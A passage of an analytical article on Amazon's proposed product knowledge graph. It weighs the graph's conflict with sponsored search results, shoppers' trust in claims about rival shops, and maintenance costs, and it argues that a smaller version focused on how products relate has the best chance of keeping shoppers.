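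If so many customers already stay, though, Amazon has to use the graph to win over the others, who may be harder to please. They include people who want the lowest price, and Amazon has a reason not to show it to them. Shendruk searched Amazon for a six-foot USB-C cable and found that the best deal among the first 25 results was the 20th. It was a pack of five that cost less than the pack of two at the top, so each cable cost less than two-fifths as much. One search for one cheap product doesn't prove much, but better data wouldn't have fixed the problem, because Amazon already had both prices.

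The cables suggest a conflict between the graph and Amazon's advertising. Sellers pay for places in search results, but a good answer saves shoppers from scrolling through them. If Amazon filled its answers with sponsored products to make up for the lost revenue, shoppers would have a reason to go back to Google, which also shows plenty of advertisements but doesn't sell products like vacuum cleaners itself.

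Shoppers would also have to trust what a shop says about its rivals' goods. A high satisfaction score may reflect fast delivery and easy returns more than impartial advice. Knox (2026) argues in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that Amazon uses many tactics to keep shoppers from finding better deals elsewhere. If he is right, a catalogue of other shops' products might leave out exactly what a careful buyer wants to know. Trust should matter less when shoppers can easily check a fact, such as whether a filter fits, than when they may never find out that another shop had a better vacuum cleaner.

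Cost could also stop the project, Reuters's sources warned in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Extracting the data would be fairly cheap, but Amazon would have to keep paying to match listings, correct errors and update other shops' prices. It could save a lot by leaving out live prices and focusing on how products relate to one another.

That smaller version also has the best chance of keeping shoppers. Amazon could probably keep many people who want to know which filter fits or which model replaced theirs, because it would have no obvious reason to mislead them and could often sell them the part. It would have a harder time keeping people who compare prices unless it changes Shop Direct, which leaves out other shops' offers for anything already sold in Amazon's store.
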